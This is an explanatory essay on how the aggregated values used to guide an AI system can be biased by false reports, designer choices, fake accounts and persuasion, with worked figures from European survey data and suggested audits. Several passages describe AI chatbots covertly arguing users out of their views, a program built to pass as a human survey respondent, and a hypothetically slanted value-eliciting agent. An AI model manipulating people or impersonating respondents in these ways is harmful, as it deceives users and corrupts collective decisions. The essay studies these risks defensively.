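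A stakeholder who reports priorities as numbers can turn a 0.6 into a 1 by changing one number, while a rater has to keep choosing the same way across many comparisons to appear equally certain. But stated numbers let a designer apply the median directly, without the estimation errors that give raters a small reason to exaggerate.

Raters also see only the questions the developer chooses to show them. They cannot misreport their preferences about a feature that never varies in the comparisons they see. But if only one person judges a question, pooled training has no other opinion on it to weigh against theirs. When every stakeholder fills in a complete value system, no entry depends on one person's report, but everyone can misreport every entry.

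## Other ways to bias the values an AI system is given

A false report by a stakeholder is only one way to bias a consensus, and other ways are often more effective. A developer can shape a model's values by choosing which raters to hire and which questions to show them, even if nobody lies. When a city collects value systems, its staff can shape the consensus by deciding whose values count, how to ask about them and which formula combines them, and outsiders can interfere at each step.

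### Baum's taxonomy

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines manipulation much more broadly than research on strategyproofness does, as any action that changes society's combined values so that the resulting decision suits the person who acted. Baum sorts these actions by the step they affect: standing (who counts), measurement (how the system learns each person's values) or aggregation (how it combines them). The table gives examples.

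| | While designers build the system | Once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only one's allies | Kill rivals, or keep them from taking part |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals, or misreport one's own values |
| Aggregation | Draw group boundaries that favour one side | None, because Baum treats any change to the formula as a design change |

Strategyproofness protects only against people misreporting their own values. It does not stop a hacker from adding false stakeholders, editing reports or altering the tally, or an outsider from deceiving the designers into doing so.

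Baum's starkest example is a system that follows the values of everyone alive. Someone could make such a system follow their own values by killing everyone who disagreed with them. Baum thinks states would consider this only if the AI system were extremely powerful, but argues that past killings already matter. Indigenous peoples tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do, so a system that counts only living people gives those values less weight than it would have without genocide.

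### Who decides which manipulations are bad

Some actions that fit Baum's definition of manipulation are good. Campaigners for women's suffrage changed whose values count, and ethics teachers change what their students value. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad, and Baum argues that they cannot get it from the consensus.

If a city asks its stakeholders whether to count people under 18, the answer may depend on whether people under 18 take part, so the city has to decide whether to include them before it asks. Choosing the formula raises the same problem. Trevorrow and Ajmeri's method derives p from people's answers about ethical principles, but somebody still has to choose how to combine those answers.

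Baum suggests three tests for a bad manipulation: whether it violates laws a society has already made through a collective process, makes standing, measurement or aggregation worse, or is wrong according to an ethical theory that doesn't depend on what people value. Killing rivals passes the second test if only living people count, because the dead no longer have standing. It fails the first in a democracy that outlaws murder, but in an authoritarian country it may fail only the third. Baum concludes that AI ethics should not rely on combined values alone, and suggests, as one option, a system that mainly maximises welfare and follows the consensus where doing so sacrifices little welfare.

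A group can use one collective procedure to judge another. For example, a referendum could decide who counts in a survey of values, but somebody also has to choose the rules of the referendum, so the same problem arises there. This seems tolerable for a city with an established electorate and courts, but a company whose model has users in many countries has no such electorate to ask.

### How much the designer decides

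In the European data of Lera-Leri and colleagues, the designer can reverse the order of the two values at p = 1 without any country lying. Weighting countries by population instead of equally lowers the priority of religiosity from 0.504 to 0.444.

The table compares design choices with the most effective lie that any one country could tell to bring the consensus closer to its own value. The last row covers only the 20 countries in the data that belong to the European Union.

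| | Median (p = 1) | Mean (p = 2) | Midpoint (p = infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 countries, equal influence, honest | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.534 | 0.580 |
| The same, after the most effective single lie | unchanged | 0.519 | 0.470 |
| Influence by population, honest | 0.444 | about 0.49 | 0.580 |
| Only EU members, equal influence, honest | 0.40 to 0.44 | 0.466 | 0.520 |

Under the median and the mean, both design choices move the consensus further than any lie could, but under the midpoint, one lie can move it further than either choice does.

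Each of these choices is easy to defend, since equal influence treats countries alike and influence by population treats people alike. Baum worries about designers who work out which defensible option gives the result they want and then present it as a matter of principle. For example, a designer who wanted religiosity to come first could choose p = infinity and justify it as protecting minorities, while one who wanted permissiveness first could choose p = 1 and population weights and justify them as democratic.

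Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how far the consensus at each p lies from the utilitarian and egalitarian results before choosing p. The plot helps decision-makers see what effect a given p has. But drawing it requires the stakeholders' reports, so decision-makers can also see which value each p favors before they choose.

How values are measured is also a choice. In the European example, someone who finds religion unimportant is counted as putting permissiveness ahead of religion, although nobody asked them to compare the two. The researchers acknowledge that secularism might seem a more natural opposite of religion, but say they chose permissiveness because it suits the survey's questions about divorce and homosexual couples.

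### How each way of asking can go wrong

The method of eliciting values affects how easily a stakeholder can misreport them. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) compare several elicitation methods. They warn that people may misreport their values and that a single misreport can significantly change an egalitarian consensus. Four of the five researchers behind the 2022 method also worked on this paper.

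| Method | What a liar has to do | What else can bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| Stating weights directly | Change a number | People may give hypothetical answers that do not match how they behave |
| Answering survey questions | Work out how the answers become weights | Wording, and a list of values chosen by experts |
| Making choices and giving reasons | Back an option they do not want, or invent a reason | Errors by whoever, or whatever, interprets the reasons |
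| Acting in daily life | Behave differently | Limits on what people can afford or do, and mistakes that look like values |

Stating weights directly gives a liar the most control. Survey questions offer some protection if respondents do not know how the designer will convert their answers, as in the European survey.

Faking a choice is riskier than faking a reason, because the city may act on the choice. Liscio and colleagues would like to use both choices and reasons, and cite a method that gives priority to the values in the reasons. That priority weakens the protection against misreporting, because a resident can choose honestly and give a false reason without risking that the city acts on a false choice.

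Behaviour is the hardest evidence of values to fake, because a resident who wanted to appear to put nature first might have to give up their car for months. It is also the hardest to interpret, since someone who drives because there is no bus looks like someone who values convenience over nature. Liscio and colleagues note the related criticism that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions, cannot estimate both what people value and how rationally they act, so a foolish choice may pass for an unusual value.

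They propose combining these methods with software agents that help people reflect. In their example, an agent detects that the value system it has estimated for a resident, Amber, differs from society's. It helps her check whether the list of values left something out or the software misinterpreted her behaviour. She may then ask for changes to the process, such as switching from a utilitarian to an egalitarian formula.

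This could correct errors, but it also lets Amber lobby for a different p after seeing the result. If agents investigate only the people who differ from the consensus, only those people are pressured to reconsider.

### False identities

The median protects against false reports, but one person can still shift it by reporting under several identities. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, give an example with reports of 1, 2 and 3, where the median is 2. If the first person creates two extra accounts and reports 1 from each, the median becomes 1, which is what that person wants. *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018) also notes that nobody gains under the median by lying or abstaining, but a person can gain by casting several identical ballots.

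Suppose 100,000 residents hold views spread evenly from 0 to 1, and someone adds 1,000 accounts that all report 1. The median and the mean both rise by about 0.005. Under the midpoint rule, extra accounts give that person no more influence, because one false report can already produce any result that several could.

Todo and colleagues found every rule that treats accounts alike, never returns a result when everybody prefers another, and never rewards anyone for creating extra accounts. In each of these rules, the designer picks a number α in advance. The consensus is α if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise the report nearest to α. With α at 0.5, the rule is the member of Moulin's family with every phantom at 0.5 except the first and last.

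Such a rule cannot depend on how many people hold a view. If 999 people hold 0 and one holds 1, the consensus is 0.5 and the total disagreement is 500, whereas a consensus of 0 would have reduced it to 1. Todo and colleagues prove that even a rule that uses a lottery cannot avoid some loss of this kind, which grows with the size of the group. A city that wants the consensus to reflect how many people hold each view has to check who is submitting the reports.

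It might instead try to discount reports that look like copies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), on combining evidence from many AI agents, explains that the reports alone cannot show which ones are independent, because identical reports may come from independent sources and very different ones may come from a single source. In a survey of values, discounting duplicates would penalise people for agreeing, while the owner of 1,000 false accounts could avoid the discount by varying the numbers they report.

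Language models make survey respondents easier to fake. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers surveys coherently and plausibly enough to evade detection, and argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human. In a reply, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the paper overstates the danger by conflating distinct risks. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. The dispute matters most for anonymous online panels. A city that invites residents from its population register can check their identities, but it can't stop them from letting a program answer for them.

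Baum raises the possibility that, if AI systems themselves gained standing, their owners could multiply a set of values by copying software. None of the copies would be a false identity, so checking identities would not help.

### Changing what people value

An actor can also bias the consensus by changing people's values. Those people then report their new values honestly, and a strategyproof rule includes those values in the consensus. Persuasion can move a median even where exaggeration cannot. If views are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and one person in a hundred moves from below the median to above it, the median rises by about 0.01.

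How easily AI systems can change people's views depends on the setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

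They conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through open persuasion. This is less reassuring when a city collects values through conversation. Residents who talk to an agent like Amber's have agreed to discuss their values at length, so a slanted agent's situation would be more like the open conversation than the covert one. The experiment covered only one economic policy, and people's basic values may be harder to change.

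Skilled persuasion is also now easier to obtain. In experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) found AI systems more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They attribute the advantage to how much information the AI systems supplied and how quickly. Coached experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. An agent that only asks questions would presumably have much less influence than one that also supplies facts.

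The timing of persuasion can also bias the values collected, because its effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation remained a month later. If a city announces a single date for collecting values, campaigners can persuade people just before it.

Baum does not regard persuasion as bad in itself, since people refine their values through open debate. Disinformation and forced assimilation are different, because they favour whoever has the most money or power over whoever has the best arguments. A designer cannot tell from the reported values whether they were shaped by open debate or by these other means.

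### Can exaggeration show how strongly people feel?

Some exaggeration may carry information that the formula would otherwise miss. Two people can both give privacy a priority of 0.7 over convenience, yet one may mind a consensus of 0.5 much more than the other. According to Baum, giving more weight to strongly held values is one of the ethically defensible ways to combine values.

Suppose stakeholder A's true value is 0.7, B's and C's are both 0.4, and the consensus is the mean. Honest reports give 0.5. If A cares five times as much as each of the others and reports 1, the mean rises to 0.6, which is 0.1 closer to A's value and 0.1 further from B's and C's. Weighted by how much each cares, A gains 0.5 and B and C lose 0.1 each, so the group as a whole is better off.

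But B and C can exaggerate too. If they each report 0.1, the mean falls to 0.4, and A ends up further from the consensus than if everyone had been honest. Exaggerating carries no penalty, so people who care little can do it as easily as people who care a lot. The scale also gives some more room to exaggerate than others. Georgia, at 0.94, can raise its report by only 0.06, however strongly Georgians feel, while Lithuania can raise its by 0.52.

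A designer who wants strength of feeling to count can ask about it separately. For example, each stakeholder could divide a fixed amount of influence among the entries, and the consensus on each entry could be the weighted median. Stakeholders would still do best to report their true positions, since more influence on a median can only pull it towards the report. The division of influence would be less reliable, because people would have reason to use it on close contests instead of on what matters most to them. They would at least have to give up influence on some entries to gain it on others, much as people show what they want by paying for it, but everyone would have the same amount of influence, which is not true of money.

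### What a body that elicits values can check

A city or company can do most to limit its own influence before it collects any reports, by publishing the list of values, the wording of the questions, whose reports count, the influence weights, p and the tie-break. In the European data, the value that comes first depends on whether the lower or the higher of the two middle reports is used, so a promise to "use the median" is not specific enough. Publishing the rule also shows stakeholders how to exploit it, which is a reason to choose a rule that still works when stakeholders know it.

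Afterwards, it can publish the results other defensible choices would have given. A reader who sees 0.504, 0.444 and 0.580 side by side knows that which of the two values ranks higher depends on the design.

The table shows two further checks of how much the result depends on individual reports. Both use the honest European data with equal influence, and the median is the lower middle report.

| | Median | Mean | Midpoint |
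|---|---|---|---|
| Published consensus | 0.48 | 0.534 | 0.580 |
| Without the lowest and highest reports | 0.48 | 0.531 | 0.555 |
| Range if any one country's report could be anything | 0.46 to 0.51 | 0.506 to 0.557 | 0.435 to 0.620 |

Removing the extremes changes little when everyone is honest. If Czechia had reported 0, the published midpoint would be 0.47, and removing the extremes would raise it to 0.555 and reverse the order. That gap suggests that one report decided the result, but not that the report was false, because a country that truly held 0 would produce the same gap.

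The check can also miss a false report when two participants lie in the same direction. If Denmark also reported 0, removing the highest and lowest reports would leave a 0 in place and give 0.435. Removing the two highest and two lowest would give 0.545, so the check needs repeating with more reports removed.

The last row shows how far one stakeholder could have moved the result. Only the range for the mean stays on one side of 0.5, so under the other two rules a single changed report could have reversed the order. Under the median, no country would have gained by changing its report.

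The range should include every possible report, not just those that would have benefited the stakeholder. Once Czechia has reported 0, no other country can profitably move the midpoint by more than 0.03, so a range limited to profitable lies would make the consensus look robust because Czechia had already distorted it.

Liscio and colleagues recommend measuring resilience to misbehaving individuals and groups, both at each stage of the process and overall. The number of false accounts needed to change the result is simple to calculate. If 52,000 of 100,000 reports are above 0.5 and the rest are below, just over 4,000 false accounts reporting below 0.5 would reverse the order under the median. A city can publish that number alongside an estimate of how many false accounts its identity checks could have missed.
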